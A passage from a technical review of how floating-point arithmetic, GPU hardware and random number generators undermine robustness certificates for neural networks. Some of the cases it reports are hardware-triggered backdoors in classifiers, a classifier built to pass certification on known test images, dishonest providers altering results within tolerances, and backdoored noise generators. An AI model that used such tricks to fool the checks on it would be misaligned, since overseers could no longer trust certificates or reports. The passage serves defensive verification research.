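Changing only the batch size, from 1 to 10, raised Order1's accuracy on a GPU from 0.11% to 98.11%. An operator who tested this network in batches of 10 and then classified live inputs one at a time would have deployed a network that is almost always wrong. Order3 behaved normally in all eight environments.

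Szász and colleagues then ran ten configurations of well-known certifiers on the first 100 test images. RefinePoly and RefineZono combine DeepPoly and DeepZ with a solver, while MN-BaB, β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN split a hard problem into smaller ones and propagate bounds through each. "Rejected" means that a certifier certified none of the images, which they count as the correct answer for all four networks.

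| Certifier | Precision | Order1 | Order2 | Order3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify | missed | rejected | missed | missed |
| MN-BaB | missed | rejected | missed | missed |
| β-CROWN (three configurations) | missed | rejected | missed | missed |
| GCP-CROWN | missed | rejected | missed | missed |
| DeepPoly and RefinePoly | missed | rejected | rejected | missed |
| DeepZ and RefineZono | missed | rejected | rejected | missed |

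When a certifier missed the problem, it usually certified as many images as for the unmodified network, typically 97 of the 100. Every certifier missed the problem in the Precision and Order3 networks. Szász and colleagues attribute the successes on Order2 to lucky details of the certifiers, such as wider intervals or a different order of operations.

The result for Order1 is less reassuring than it looks. The exact value of its sum is 15, so the real-number network also shifts its predictions, and any certifier with real-arithmetic soundness has to reject it. MIPVerify and MN-BaB did not even need sound bounds to do so, because their own environments triggered the shift. For Order2, Order3 and the float32 version of Precision, exact arithmetic gives normal behaviour. Certificates for these networks are true of the real-number network and false only in some deployments. (One β-CROWN configuration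 itself ran in float32, so it faced the version of Precision that misbehaves in float64. That version also misbehaves in exact arithmetic, so this configuration failed even as a real-arithmetic certifier.)

The Order3 result is the most open to dispute, because nobody saw the network misbehave and its certificates may have been true in all eight environments. Szász and colleagues reply that it is very hard to determine which orders a complex system might use, so a certifier should be prepared for all of them. Their argument is convincing when the operator cannot rule out an order, but one who controls the order could reasonably accept the certificate.

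Szász and colleagues agree that networks with weights this large are easy to notice. Work on hardware-triggered backdoors by Möller, Imgrund and colleagues shows that a network can depend on its environment without such weights. They made small changes to three standard image classifiers so that one chosen image received different labels on two GPU models. In float32, this worked in at least about 94% of attempts for every pair of GPUs whose results differed at all, and the altered networks kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. Changing the batch size removed the effect in some deployments and left it almost intact in others. Running the float32 models in mixed precision left it in place in 10% to 25% of cases.

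This second attack threatens certificates less because it moves the decision boundary very close to the chosen image. The image's certified radius is then close to zero, so even a certifier that is sound only in real arithmetic would not certify it at an ordinary radius.

### How far an order-independent bound reaches

The factor γₙ in Murray's check covers every order in which a machine can add n products. For the sum of nine ones and 2^24, nine additions in float32 can cause an error of up to γ₉ × (2^24 + 9), slightly more than 9. The network that starts with 2^24 has an error of exactly 9, just within the bound. For the sum of squares on the two GPUs, each term goes through at most 199 roundings, which allows a relative error of up to 1.2 × 10^-5. The H100's error was about 9 × 10^-7.

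The certificate also remains valid if the operator computes the margin at x with one summation order and deploys the network with another, because both error bounds in the check are relative to the exact margin. However, Murray's machine-checked proof covers only left-to-right sums. For other orders, he relies on a standard textbook result.

Murray's program cannot run on the convolutional networks that Szász and colleagues built, but the key step is easy to work out by hand. For the 512 ones and W in Order3, the float32 error bound is about 513, which is larger than the correct result of 512. The check therefore cannot rule out a result of 0 and would have to allow for an error large enough to shift the predictions. The same is true of the Precision network in float32, where the bound is about 2 for a sum whose exact value is 1. In float64, the bound for that network is about 4 × 10^-9.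 The check could correctly certify the network for float64, but the certificate would be false if the operator deployed the network in float32.

A certificate for float32 also covers a float64 run of the same weights, because every rounding allowance is smaller in float64. It does not cover coarser formats, where the allowances are larger and the weights may change.

Fast convolution algorithms are outside the bound for a different reason. γₙ applies to a sum of the original products, whereas Winograd convolution first combines inputs with each other and so handles numbers that do not occur in the ordinary sum. Take a filter with the weights 1, 0 and 0, and the inputs 1, 0 and 2^25. Ordinary convolution computes 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 + 2^25 × 0 = 1 without any error. The Winograd method adds three other products instead:

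(1 − 2^25) × 1 + (0 + 2^25) × ½ + (2^25 − 0) × ½.

In exact arithmetic this is also 1. In float32, 1 − 2^25 rounds to −2^25 and the total is 0. The error is 1, but the bound for three products is γ₃ × 1, about 0.0000002. Ordinary images cause much smaller errors, but Jia and Rinard refuted more certificates with Winograd than with any other algorithm they used.

Matrix units break the assumption that a single operation has a relative error of at most u, which is 2^-24 in float32. Rounding 1 plus a number just below 2^-23 to the nearest float32 number gives 1 + 2^-23, whereas cutting off the extra digits gives 1, with an error of almost 2u. Murray notes that directed rounding requires replacing u with 2u. That change alone is not enough for a unit that also discards digits before the addition, so a certificate for such hardware needs its own error analysis. He leaves fused operators, hardware-specific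 routines and reduced-precision accelerators to future work.

| Change in the environment | Does a float32 certificate based on γₙ still hold? |
|---|---|
| Different order of additions, for example because of batch size, vector width or atomic additions | Yes, if every operation rounds to the nearest float32 number |
| Fused multiply-add in place of separate operations | Yes in principle, because there are fewer roundings |
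| Same weights in float64 | Yes |
| Flushing of subnormals | Only with the enlarged constants |
| Float16, bfloat16 or rounded weights | No |
| Winograd or Fourier-based convolution | No |
| Matrix units that cut off digits | Not without a separate error analysis |

Szász and colleagues conclude that a deployment-sound certifier would have to make strong assumptions about the environment, because the problem otherwise requires an impractical amount of computation. They do not propose such a certifier. Their main example is a deterministic environment, in which bound propagation is sound if it follows the machine's exact order of operations, precision and rounding. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which spaces its numbers evenly and can keep the rounding error within a known bound.

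Murray's check does not require the operator to know the order of the additions, but it still makes the strong assumption that the network computes ordinary sums in a known format with standard rounding. A library that switches to Winograd convolution or to a matrix unit invalidates this assumption too, possibly without any change to the operator's own code.

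## Fixing and checking the computing environment

An operator who cannot bound every possible environment can fix one, record it and check that the network still runs in it. If the calculation is repeatable, each input has only one possible result, so the certifier has a single function to analyse. But repeatable results can still be wrong. The classifier that adds 2^24 to its input and then subtracts 2^24 makes the same error on every run. A fixed environment still needs either an error bound or an exact model of its arithmetic.

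### What makes a GPU calculation repeatable

Hardware and software together determine the order in which a GPU adds the terms of a sum. The matrix units (tensor cores on Nvidia chips, matrix cores on AMD chips) add small groups of products in a pattern built into the hardware. Software determines how to split a long sum into these groups and combine the partial results. It normally selects a routine based on the matrix shapes, number format and library version, so the same call on the same machine uses the same order each time. Atomic additions are the exception, because their order varies with memory traffic, clock speed and temperature.

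Cankaya measured how much an operator has to hold constant. The tests ran language models with unmodified inference software on rented Nvidia GPUs, with no deterministic mode switched on. Unless a routine used atomic additions, repeated runs agreed in every bit when these conditions stayed the same:

- the GPU product;
- the weights, in the format in which they run;
- the way the model is divided among GPUs;
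- the software versions, including any custom routines;
- the batch size.

Different physical cards of the same product also gave the same results. In one test, seven products fell into four groups, with identical results within each group. Two versions of the H100 shared a group with the H200. Cankaya attributes the differences to changes in chip generation. But the A40 and the A100 gave different results even though both belong to Nvidia's Ampere generation, so an operator should record the exact product.

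Batch size is the hardest condition to keep fixed, because a live system groups whatever requests arrive together. One solution is to use kernels (the routines that run on a GPU) whose order of additions does not depend on the batch. Cankaya cites a throughput loss of about 20% for such kernels from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, while DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for the ones behind its V4 model. According to Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, DeepSeek replaced Nvidia's matrix library, cuBLAS, with its own and avoided splitting sums into separately computed parts wherever it could. In training, it gave each processor a private buffer and added the buffers in a fixed order, which removed the atomic additions.

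Libraries also offer modes that give repeatable results under certain conditions. Intel guarantees identical results from oneMKL only while the program, the processor instructions it uses and the number of threads stay the same, and fixing the instructions can more than halve the library's speed. PyTorch's guarantee covers only one release on one platform. A certificate that relies on such a mode needs a new check after every update.

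### Models of matrix units

Certifiers have no public specification of what a matrix unit computes. *Generalized Methodology for Determining Numerical Features of Hardware Floating-Point Matrix Multipliers* (2025) notes that IEEE 754 leaves operations such as long sums to the implementer. Researchers therefore infer the arithmetic by testing the hardware.

In *MMA-Sim*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran each matrix instruction on specially chosen numbers. To find the order of additions, they set one term to a huge value X, another to −X and all the others to the same tiny value y. Every y that the unit adds before X and −X cancel is lost, so the output divided by y is the number of terms added afterwards. Repeating this with X and −X in different positions reveals the whole order. To find the precision, they computed −1 + 1 + ε and kept halving ε until it vanished from the result. They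 found the rounding rule from sums that lie a quarter or three quarters of the way between two representable numbers.

From these tests, the researchers wrote an algorithm for each instruction. They compared its outputs with the hardware's on more than a million sets of random inputs and corrected it after any mismatch. Nine algorithms were enough for nine GPUs. The final outputs matched the hardware's in every bit, except in the encoding of some "not a number" results.

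| Matrix unit | Inputs | How it adds | Does the factor γₙ still apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, since Ampere | float64 | One standard fused multiply-add after another | Yes |
| AMD MI250X and MI300X | float32, float64 | One standard fused multiply-add after another | Yes |
| AMD MI250X | 16-bit | Standard float32 operations, with subnormals set to zero | Only with an allowance for the lost subnormals |
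| Nvidia A100 | 16-bit | Aligns eight products and the running total, then cuts off low digits | No |
| AMD MI300X | 16-bit | Aligns the terms and rounds some of them down | No |
| Nvidia H100 | 8-bit | Like the A100, but keeps far fewer digits | No |

The first two rows show that a network that runs in float64 on these Nvidia units, or in float32 on these AMD units, stays within the assumptions of Murray's bound even though it uses a matrix unit.

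For the A100, the model is detailed enough to derive a replacement for γₙ. Each step adds eight products to the running total, and the term with the largest exponent, e, keeps all its digits. Each of the other eight terms loses less than 2^-24 × 2^e, and 2^e is no larger than the sum of the absolute values of the nine terms (if the inputs are normal numbers). The alignment error is therefore less than 8u times that sum, where u = 2^-24. Truncating the result to float32 adds up to another 2u. A sum of 784 products takes 98 steps, so its relative error is at most about 980u, or 5.8 × 10^-5, compared with 4.7 × 10^-5 for ordinary float32 additions. The undocumented hardware makes the bound only about a quarter larger. The network also rounds the inputs of every layer to 16 bits, which adds a separate, larger error.

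The H100's 8-bit mode keeps 13 fractional digits instead of 24, and one instruction adds 32 products. The same reasoning gives a worst-case relative error of about 0.004 per instruction, and 0.39 for the 3,072 products in the first layer of a CIFAR-10 network if the software leaves the whole sum to the unit. A bound that large would probably be too loose to certify anything.

Xie and colleagues give an example in which the MI300X unit computes 2048 × 2048 − 2048 × 2048 − 0.000001 as −0.25, because it rounds the small term down after aligning it with the large ones. The error is about 250,000 times the size of the correct answer, but only 3 × 10^-8, or half of u, relative to the sum of the absolute values of the terms, which is about 8.4 million. Error bounds for certificates already use that sum, so they can cover this behaviour once someone has worked out the constant.

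An unnoticed setting can cause larger errors than any of these rounding rules. In the TF32 mode of Nvidia's matrix units, the program supplies float32 numbers and the hardware ignores the last 13 bits of each. The relative error of an input can then approach 2^-10, which is 16,384 times the unit roundoff of float32. A certificate that assumes float32 arithmetic therefore does not cover a network that runs in this mode.

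### How far a certifier can trust these models

A million random tests without a mismatch show, with 95% confidence, that the model fails on fewer than about three in a million random inputs. They are weak evidence about inputs that an attacker selects. One output of the A100's 16-bit instruction depends on 544 input bits, so testing every case is impossible. Cankaya could test every case for a simpler operation, the hardware exponential, by recording its result for all 2^32 possible inputs in a 4-gigabyte table.

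Independent work reduces the risk of a shared mistake. In *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, Khattak and Mikaitis (2025) modelled nine Nvidia GPUs and also refined their models through large-scale random tests. Like Xie and colleagues, they found that the float64 units perform a chain of standard fused multiply-adds. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) extends the same software to AMD. Its model of the older CDNA 1 design adds all the terms exactly and rounds once, which would suit a certifier better than any unit in the table.

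A certificate has to cover a ball of inputs, but a simulator calculates the output for only one input at a time, so the most practical use of a model is to derive an error constant from it by hand, as above for the A100. The alternative is to write the unit's behaviour as logical formulas that a solver can reason about for all inputs at once. Valpey and colleagues (2025) did this for three generations of Nvidia hardware. Their solver generated inputs that distinguish one machine from another, and the results contradicted some earlier descriptions based on hand-made tests. A large network contains millions of such operations, so a solver probably can't handle them all together.

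### Reconstructing and comparing GPU routines

A model of the matrix unit does not specify how the library splits a long sum into instructions. Yang and colleagues recovered this for cuBLAS, whose code is closed. They used the same method, with two large values that cancel and one small value that survives or disappears, and moved the large pair along the sum to find where each part ends. In one sum of 576 products, the positions at which the small value reappeared in the output showed that the library had split the sum into three parts of 192. They used such measurements to write a table of the order of additions for every matrix shape, and built their own version of the library from it.

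On Nvidia's GB300, they compared the two on 110,813 random shapes in float16, with ten sets of inputs for each. The results were identical in every byte for all but 60 shapes, where cuBLAS was at fault because it drops the last few terms of some very long sums. If all the inputs are 1 and the sum has 8,648 terms, the correct answer is 8,648, but the affected routine returns 8,640. This error of 8 exceeds the float32 rounding bound for the sum, which is about 4.5. No certificate based on rounding analysis covers a library that leaves out terms. The ordinary matrix function in PyTorch does not reach the faulty routine, but a program that calls the library directly can.

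Yang and colleagues also let programmers specify the order of additions. They changed the compiler of Triton, a language for GPU routines, so that it adds the terms of a sum in a balanced tree, first adding neighbours, then adding the sums of those pairs, and so on. After tuning, 19 of 27 test routines ran within 10% of the speed of versions with a free order. The tree would also help a certifier by reducing the error factor. In a balanced tree of 784 products, each product goes through at most 11 roundings instead of 784, which lowers the float32 error factor from 4.7 × 10^-5 to 6.6 × 10^-7. In float16, the factor for 3,072 products would fall from 3.5 to about 0.006. However, the compiler change applies to ordinary sums, and matrix units still add one group after another. To get the smaller factor, a network would have to run without the matrix units, which would lose much of its speed.

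Their third tool compares two compiled routines without running them. It follows one symbolic thread through the assembly code, builds the tree of additions behind every output, and sorts the branches where order has no effect. If the trees match, the routines produce the same bits. If the tool cannot interpret an instruction, it treats the routines as different unless the instruction's text is the same in both. In tests on 51,152 compiled versions for Nvidia and 4,500 for AMD, every pair it classed as equivalent gave identical output. However, it often treats equivalent routines as different. For most kernels it found up to 2.5 times as many classes as existed, and in the worst case 23 times as many.

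An operator could use such a checker to keep a certificate valid while tuning for speed. Tuning software normally times many versions of a routine and keeps the fastest, regardless of the order in which it adds numbers. With the checker, it considers only the versions that match the certified one. The checker doesn't cover the translation of assembly code into machine instructions. Nvidia's tools do this, sometimes only when the program loads, and Yang and colleagues warn that a driver update could change the result.

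### Integer and fixed-point networks

Integer addition does not round, so its order makes no difference. In an 8-bit network, each weight and each input is an integer between −127 and 127 multiplied by a scaling factor. The product of two such integers is at most 16,129 in magnitude, and a 32-bit accumulator can hold the sum of up to 133,144 of them without overflowing. Within that limit, batch size, vector width and atomic additions have no effect on the sum. Fixed-point numbers, which are integers with an implied scale such as 2^-16, have the same advantage. Rounding a product back to that scale introduces an error of at most half a step, however large the product is.

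Programs often return to floating point between layers, where they multiply each sum by a scaling factor and round the result to 8 bits. Suppose the sum is 25 and the factor is 0.1, which float32 stores as slightly more than 0.1. In float32 arithmetic, the product rounds to exactly 2.5, which then rounds to 2 because ties go to the even neighbour. In float64 with the same stored factor, the product is 2.50000004, which rounds to 3. A difference of less than a ten-millionth therefore changes the 8-bit result by a whole step. Expressing each factor as an integer divided by a power of two avoids this, because rescaling then needs only an integer multiplication and a shift.

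Many models described as "INT4" or "INT8" store integer weights to save memory but convert them to floating point before multiplying. The atomic additions Cankaya found were in the conversion kernels of such models. One 8-billion-parameter model gave repeatable outputs with one kernel and different outputs on every run with another.

Interval bounds are simple for a network that uses integers throughout. Rescaling, rounding and clipping never reverse the order of two numbers, so the certifier only has to track the two ends of each interval, which it can do exactly. The certificate then has deployment soundness on any machine that implements the integer operations correctly. Exact certification, however, is harder for these networks than for real-number networks. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2021) proves that the bit-exact problem is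 PSPACE-hard, which most computer scientists believe makes it harder than any problem in NP.

The certifier has to analyse the integer network itself. *How Many Bits Does It Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) shows that quantisation can create or destroy robustness, and that adding bits does not always help. The loss of accuracy varies with the task and the number of bits, and is usually small at 8 bits. An operator should compare verified robust accuracy before and after quantisation, because small changes to the margins may affect certificates more than they affect ordinary accuracy.

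Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, calculate how confident a quantised network must be to guarantee that it agrees with the original floating-point network. When its confidence is lower, the system runs the original network instead. The system therefore always returns the original network's class, so in principle a certificate for the original also applies to the combined system. However, their calculation uses mixed-integer linear programming, so a floating-point solver could introduce the same errors that Zombori and colleagues exploited.

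Exact sums are also possible for floating-point inputs. Yang and colleagues mention the Ozaki scheme, which splits each number into 8-bit pieces, multiplies the pieces on a GPU's integer units and adds the results exactly. The scheme takes several times as much computation as an ordinary product.

### Checking results by exact recomputation

If a certificate depends on a declared environment, someone has to check that live results come from that environment. This matters most when another company runs the hardware, since that company could save money by switching to a coarser number format.

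Cankaya checks a result by recomputing it and comparing every bit. The recomputation doesn't need the same GPU, because Cankaya wrote an emulator that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces each rounding step. For the feed-forward part of a language model with 4 billion parameters, the emulator's output exactly matched that of four Nvidia products. It also matched a complete run of the model on an A100. It did not match the H100 for short texts of 100 tokens, where cuBLAS switched to a kernel whose order of additions is unknown. In one matrix product, 37.9% of the values differed.

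Emulation is slow, so Cankaya proposes checking a random sample of runs. If a provider misreports 0.1% of its runs, a sample of 3,200 has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. That is enough to catch a provider that routinely misreports runs, but it gives little protection to a security-critical system where an attacker needs to alter only one decision. If one run in a million is false, the same sample has a 0.3% chance of including it. For a small image classifier, it may be practical to recompute every decision instead.

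### Checking results within a tolerance

*TAO* allows the recomputation to run on different hardware and accepts small differences. A provider publishes its result with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the data. Anyone can rerun the model and challenge the result. The two parties then narrow the disagreement to a single operation, such as one matrix product, and compare its output within a tolerance. The settings this requires slowed an 8-billion-parameter model by 0.3% in normal use.

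The tolerance can come from a rounding-error bound or from measurements. To measure it, the researchers ran each model with 50 inputs on four types of GPU, recorded how much each operation's results differed between GPUs, and multiplied the largest differences by three. For the language models, these thresholds are 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the theoretical bounds.

They then tested whether a dishonest provider could change the final decision by making small alterations within every operation's tolerance. The table shows how often the attack succeeded, with ranges covering targets that were easier or harder to reach.

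| Model | Measured thresholds | Probabilistic bound | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 (images) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BERT-large (text classification) | 0% | 0% | 14.6–58.6% |
| Qwen3-8B (language model) | 0% | 0.6–2.4% | 6.4–12.6% |

The measured thresholds also raised no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs. They are the better choice for catching a dishonest provider.

### Why a measured tolerance cannot replace an error bound

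Fifty ordinary inputs do not establish an upper limit on the largest error in the ball, so they do not justify using the same thresholds in a certificate. This holds even though a deduction 100 times smaller would certify many more inputs.

The measurements also show only how far GPUs differ from one another, whereas a certifier needs the distance from the exact result. Suppose a program starts with 2^24 and adds 1 a hundred times in float32. Rounding discards every 1, so the result is 100 too low. If all four GPUs add the terms in this order, they all make the same error and the measured difference is zero.

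The probabilistic bound fails on the same sum. It assumes that rounding errors behave like independent random numbers and partly cancel, so it grows with the square root of the number of additions. *TAO* uses a version that should hold with a probability of at least 99.93%. For this sum, that bound is about 40, but the true error is 100 because every rounding goes in the same direction. The worst-case bound is slightly more than 100, so it holds. Matrix units that cut off digits routinely make such one-sided errors whenever the terms are all positive, so the probabilistic bound can fail on ordinary networks.

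A tolerance check and a certificate can still work together if the certificate allows for the tolerance. If the check accepts final scores that each differ from the certified environment's by up to τ, a margin can be up to 2τ smaller than in that environment, so the certifier has to subtract 2τ as well as its rounding allowance. *TAO* does not supply this τ, because it sets tolerances for single operations and does not calculate their combined effect on the final scores.

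### Faults in memory

A certificate applies to particular weights, and memory faults can change them after certification. The effect depends on which bit flips. Flipping the lowest bit of a float32 weight of 0.5 changes it by 6 × 10^-8, but flipping the highest bit of its exponent turns it into 1.7 × 10^38. A single flip can change an 8-bit integer weight by at most 128 steps, which limits the damage but can still invalidate a certificate.

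Such flips happen by accident, but attackers can also cause them. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) showed in *GPUHammer* that a program can flip bits in the memory of a GPU it shares with other users, and that a single flip in a weight can ruin an image classifier. The main protection is error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits with each block of data and typically corrects one flipped bit and detects two. On some GPUs it is optional, and it somewhat reduces speed and capacity, so an operator should confirm that it is switched on.

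*TAO* shows how to detect a wrong file or a deliberate replacement of the weights, which error correction misses. It hashes every block of weights together with its number format and shape, and combines the hashes into a single value that the model's owner publishes in advance. Changing any bit changes this value. For a certificate, the hash has to cover the weights in their deployed form, after any rounding or conversion. A check at load time does not detect later changes in GPU memory, so a long-running system has to repeat it.

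Faults can also occur in the arithmetic itself, and hashing the weights does not reveal them. A repeatable environment makes these faults easier to find. If two cards of the same product produce different bits from the same input, with the same software and batch size and no atomic additions, rounding cannot explain the difference and one of the cards has made an error.

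## Randomised smoothing on finite-precision machines

Randomised smoothing doesn't need a bound on the network's rounding errors, because its guarantee holds however the base network computes its answer. Cohen and colleagues prove the guarantee for any base classifier, even one whose output is partly random, so it covers a float16 network whose accumulation order varies. Voráček and Hein add in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2023) that the output must not depend on earlier calls. The proof also needs Gaussian noise with an exactly known distribution, which ordinary software does not supply.

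### From votes to a radius

The smoothed classifier, g, returns the base classifier's most likely class under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy of x is assigned to the top class, A. In the two-class form, g returns A for every input closer to x than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

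The formula works like a Lipschitz check. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of robust network designs, explains that Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, however steep the base classifier is. Class A keeps its majority until Φ⁻¹(p) falls to 0, which requires moving the input by at least σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the certifier estimates it:

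1. It classifies a few noisy copies of x and takes the most frequent class as A.
2. It classifies n new noisy copies and counts the votes for A.
3. It calculates a lower bound on p that is too high with probability at most α. The usual choice is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which comes directly from the binomial distribution of the count.
4. If the bound is above 1/2, it puts the bound into the formula and returns A with the radius. Otherwise it abstains.

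*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) gives n = 100,000 and α = 0.001 as the standard values. If σ is 0.5 and 99,000 of the 100,000 copies vote for A, the lower bound on p is 0.98899 and R is 0.5 × 2.29 = 1.145. Using the observed share of 0.99 instead of the lower bound would give an R of 1.163.

The sample size also limits the radius. If all n votes agree, the lower bound is α^(1/n), so with the standard values no radius can exceed 3.81σ. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) used 200 samples, which at α = 0.001 would limit the radius to 1.83σ.

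### How a noisy value reveals its source

The guarantee would still hold if a machine drew exact Gaussian noise, added it exactly to the input and rounded only the sum, because the rounding would count as part of the base classifier. Ordinary software rounds the noise before adding it, which leaves information about the input in the result.

Voráček and Hein illustrate the problem with a toy 8-bit format, in which numbers between 2 and 4 are 0.125 apart and numbers between 4 and 8 are 0.25 apart. Adding noise of −4.5 to the input 6.5 gives 2, and adding −4.25 gives 2.25. The format has no number between −4.5 and −4.25, so the noisy value can never be 2.125. The input 2 does produce 2.125 when the noise is 0.125. A noisy value of 2.125 therefore proves that the input was not 6.5.

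They use the same effect in a classifier with one ordinary floating-point input. The classifier subtracts 210/255 (about 0.82) from the noisy value, adds it back, and returns class 1 if this restores the noisy value exactly and class 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic it would always return class 1. On a computer with σ = 0.5, practically all noisy copies of 210/255 pass the test, but only 46% of the noisy copies of 0 do, so the smoothed classifier assigns the two inputs to different classes. The certifier nevertheless gives 210/255 a radius of 1.26, although 0 is only 0.82 away. The demonstration uses a simpler and looser bound than Clopper–Pearson, which would make the error larger, with a radius of 1.9. The construction also works in float64.

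The proof relies on overlap between the noisy copies of neighbouring inputs, which allows votes at one input to provide information about the other. In floating point, this overlap can almost disappear for images. Voráček and Hein consider a CIFAR-10 image in which at least half of the 3,072 values are above 4/255. By changing values by at most 2/255 each, they can ensure that each noisy value in that half has at most a 99% chance of also being possible for the changed image. The chance that all 1,536 are possible is at most 0.99^1536, or about 2 × 10^-7. Even among 100,000 noisy copies, there is at most about a 2% chance that any could have come from the changed image.

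### False certificates on CIFAR-10

Voráček and Hein built a classifier that recognises noisy copies of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which they had sorted into two classes. With σ = 1 and α = 0.001, the standard procedure certifies all 1,000 images at a radius of 3, but every image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. Within each class, the same perturbation works for every image. It changes one value by 240/255 and all the others by 1/255.

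This classifier is useless on new images, but a dishonest supplier could use it near the known test images and an ordinary network everywhere else. An agency that certified the product on a public or leaked test set would see excellent certificates, but customers would get an ordinary network without that robustness. Voráček and Hein compare this to the diesel cars that detected emissions tests.

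### Noise with an exactly known distribution

One possible repair is to round the noisy image to a coarse grid before the network receives it. Voráček and Hein estimate that float32 errors would then not affect about 99.7% of noisy CIFAR-10 images and 86% of noisy ImageNet images, which are much larger. The repair is less effective in float16, and it does not fix errors in the software that generates the noise.

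Their own procedure avoids floating-point noise altogether. For images with 8-bit values, it works as follows:

1. Make rounding part of the base classifier, so that the network receives only whole intensity levels. The range extends some way below 0 and above 255 to leave room for the noise.
2. For each whole number, calculate the probability that exact Gaussian noise would round to it, using software with arbitrary precision. With σ = 0.25, or 63.75 levels, the probability of zero is about 0.63%.
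3. Divide the 2^64 possible values of a 64-bit integer among these whole numbers in proportion to their probabilities.
4. For each pixel value, draw a random 64-bit integer, look up the noise it stands for, add the noise in integer arithmetic and clip the sum to the permitted range.
5. If a draw falls exactly on the border between two noise values, where the division in step 3 had to round, count that noisy copy as a vote against A.
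6. Count the votes and calculate the radius as before.

The resulting images have the same distribution as images with exact Gaussian noise added and then rounded, so the original proof applies if rounding is treated as the network's first step. The chance that any of 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet image needs step 5 is less than 4 in a million. The radius calculation still has to round in the safe direction, as in the interval method of Jin and colleagues.

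In the one-input example, the new procedure certifies a radius of 0.6, which no longer reaches the input 0. Results for ordinary networks hardly change. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, the share certified at each radius differed from the standard procedure's by at most 0.4 percentage points, in either direction. The table shows the time per image on a V100 graphics processor.

| Network | Samples | Standard procedure | Sound, same noise for all images | Sound, new noise for each image |
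|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 100,000 | 9.82 s | 9.87 s | 31.70 s |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 10,000 | 8.65 s | 8.67 s | 129 s |

Reusing the noise is valid for a fixed test set but risky in a live system. The bound on p holds for an image chosen without knowledge of the noise. An attacker who learns the stored noise can search for an image on which the votes it produces are misleading. A system that certifies live inputs should therefore allow for the time in the last column, although Voráček and Hein consider the extra time an implementation matter.

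Inputs that do not lie on a grid need another step. The certifier can round x to a grid point, certify that point and subtract the distance between the two from the radius. With 3,072 values and a spacing of 1/1000, this distance is at most 0.028. (The paper gives 0.055, which is twice the value of its own formula.)

Integer noise alone does not guarantee soundness. *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks* (2021) runs the whole method in integers and draws noise from the discrete Gaussian, which gives each integer a probability proportional to the height of the bell curve there. Voráček and Hein could not verify the paper's proof. The distribution function of integer noise rises in steps, so two different probabilities p can give the same region of noisy inputs, but the proof requires that region to have probability p. Rounded Gaussian noise avoids the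 problem because the proof applies to the noise before rounding.

More recent work does not always use sound noise. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) recertifies a published CIFAR-10 model with ordinary library functions and explicitly does not claim soundness against floating-point attacks. It also examines a larger statistical problem in AuditVotes, a smoothing method whose code discards low-confidence predictions before counting votes. AuditVotes computes the radius from the top class's share of the remaining votes, but its proof concerns that class's share of all noisy copies.

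Suppose that σ is 0.5, that 60,000 of 100,000 copies pass the filter and that 57,000 of these vote for A. Ignoring sampling error, the radius is 0.82 if it is calculated from A's 95% share of the copies that pass, but only 0.09 if it is calculated from A's 57% share of all copies. A more general formula that also uses the 3% of copies that vote against A gives 0.51. Rounding error in an ordinary network is unlikely to affect the radius as much as the filter does.

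The computation that sampling requires also limits where operators can use the method. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sampling of noisy inputs with a calculation on class probabilities and reports speedups of up to 494 times on small devices such as the Raspberry Pi 4. A security-critical deployment would then need a rounding analysis of that calculation.

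### Attacks on the random number generator

Voráček and Hein's procedure assumes a source of fair coin tosses. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) study an attacker who controls this source but cannot alter the network or the images. The source might be a random number generator supplied by a software library or a cloud provider. They cite a precedent from cryptography, where the US National Security Agency placed a backdoor in a standard generator.

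The certifier multiplies Φ⁻¹(p) by the σ that the operator declared. If the actual noise is half as wide, the noisy copies stay closer to x, and the radius is twice as large as it should be for that p. Dahiya and colleagues changed the shape of the noise in less obvious ways. They ran the standard procedure on 500 CIFAR-10 images with a declared σ of 0.25 and 10,000 samples, and compared the radii with those from an unaltered generator.

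| Change to the noise | Images with a radius more than 1.5 times too large | Largest factor | Passes in NIST's frequency test, out of 1,000 | p-value in a normality test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed to one side, strongest version | 28% | 81 | 0 | 3 × 10^-44 |
| Skewed to one side, weakest version | 9% | 18 | 299 | 2 × 10^-6 |
| More values near zero, strongest version | 26% | 41 | 0 | 5 × 10^-24 |
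| More values near zero, weakest version | 7% | 6 | 309 | 0.045 |

The factor of 81 is less dramatic than it sounds, because no radius can exceed 0.80 with these settings and the honest radius of that image must therefore have been below 0.01. The experiment measures how much the radii grew, but not how many certificates became false. To estimate the danger, Dahiya and colleagues rely on an ImageNet result from Cohen and colleagues, who found adversarial examples 17% of the time within 1.5 times the certified radius and 53% of the time within twice the radius.

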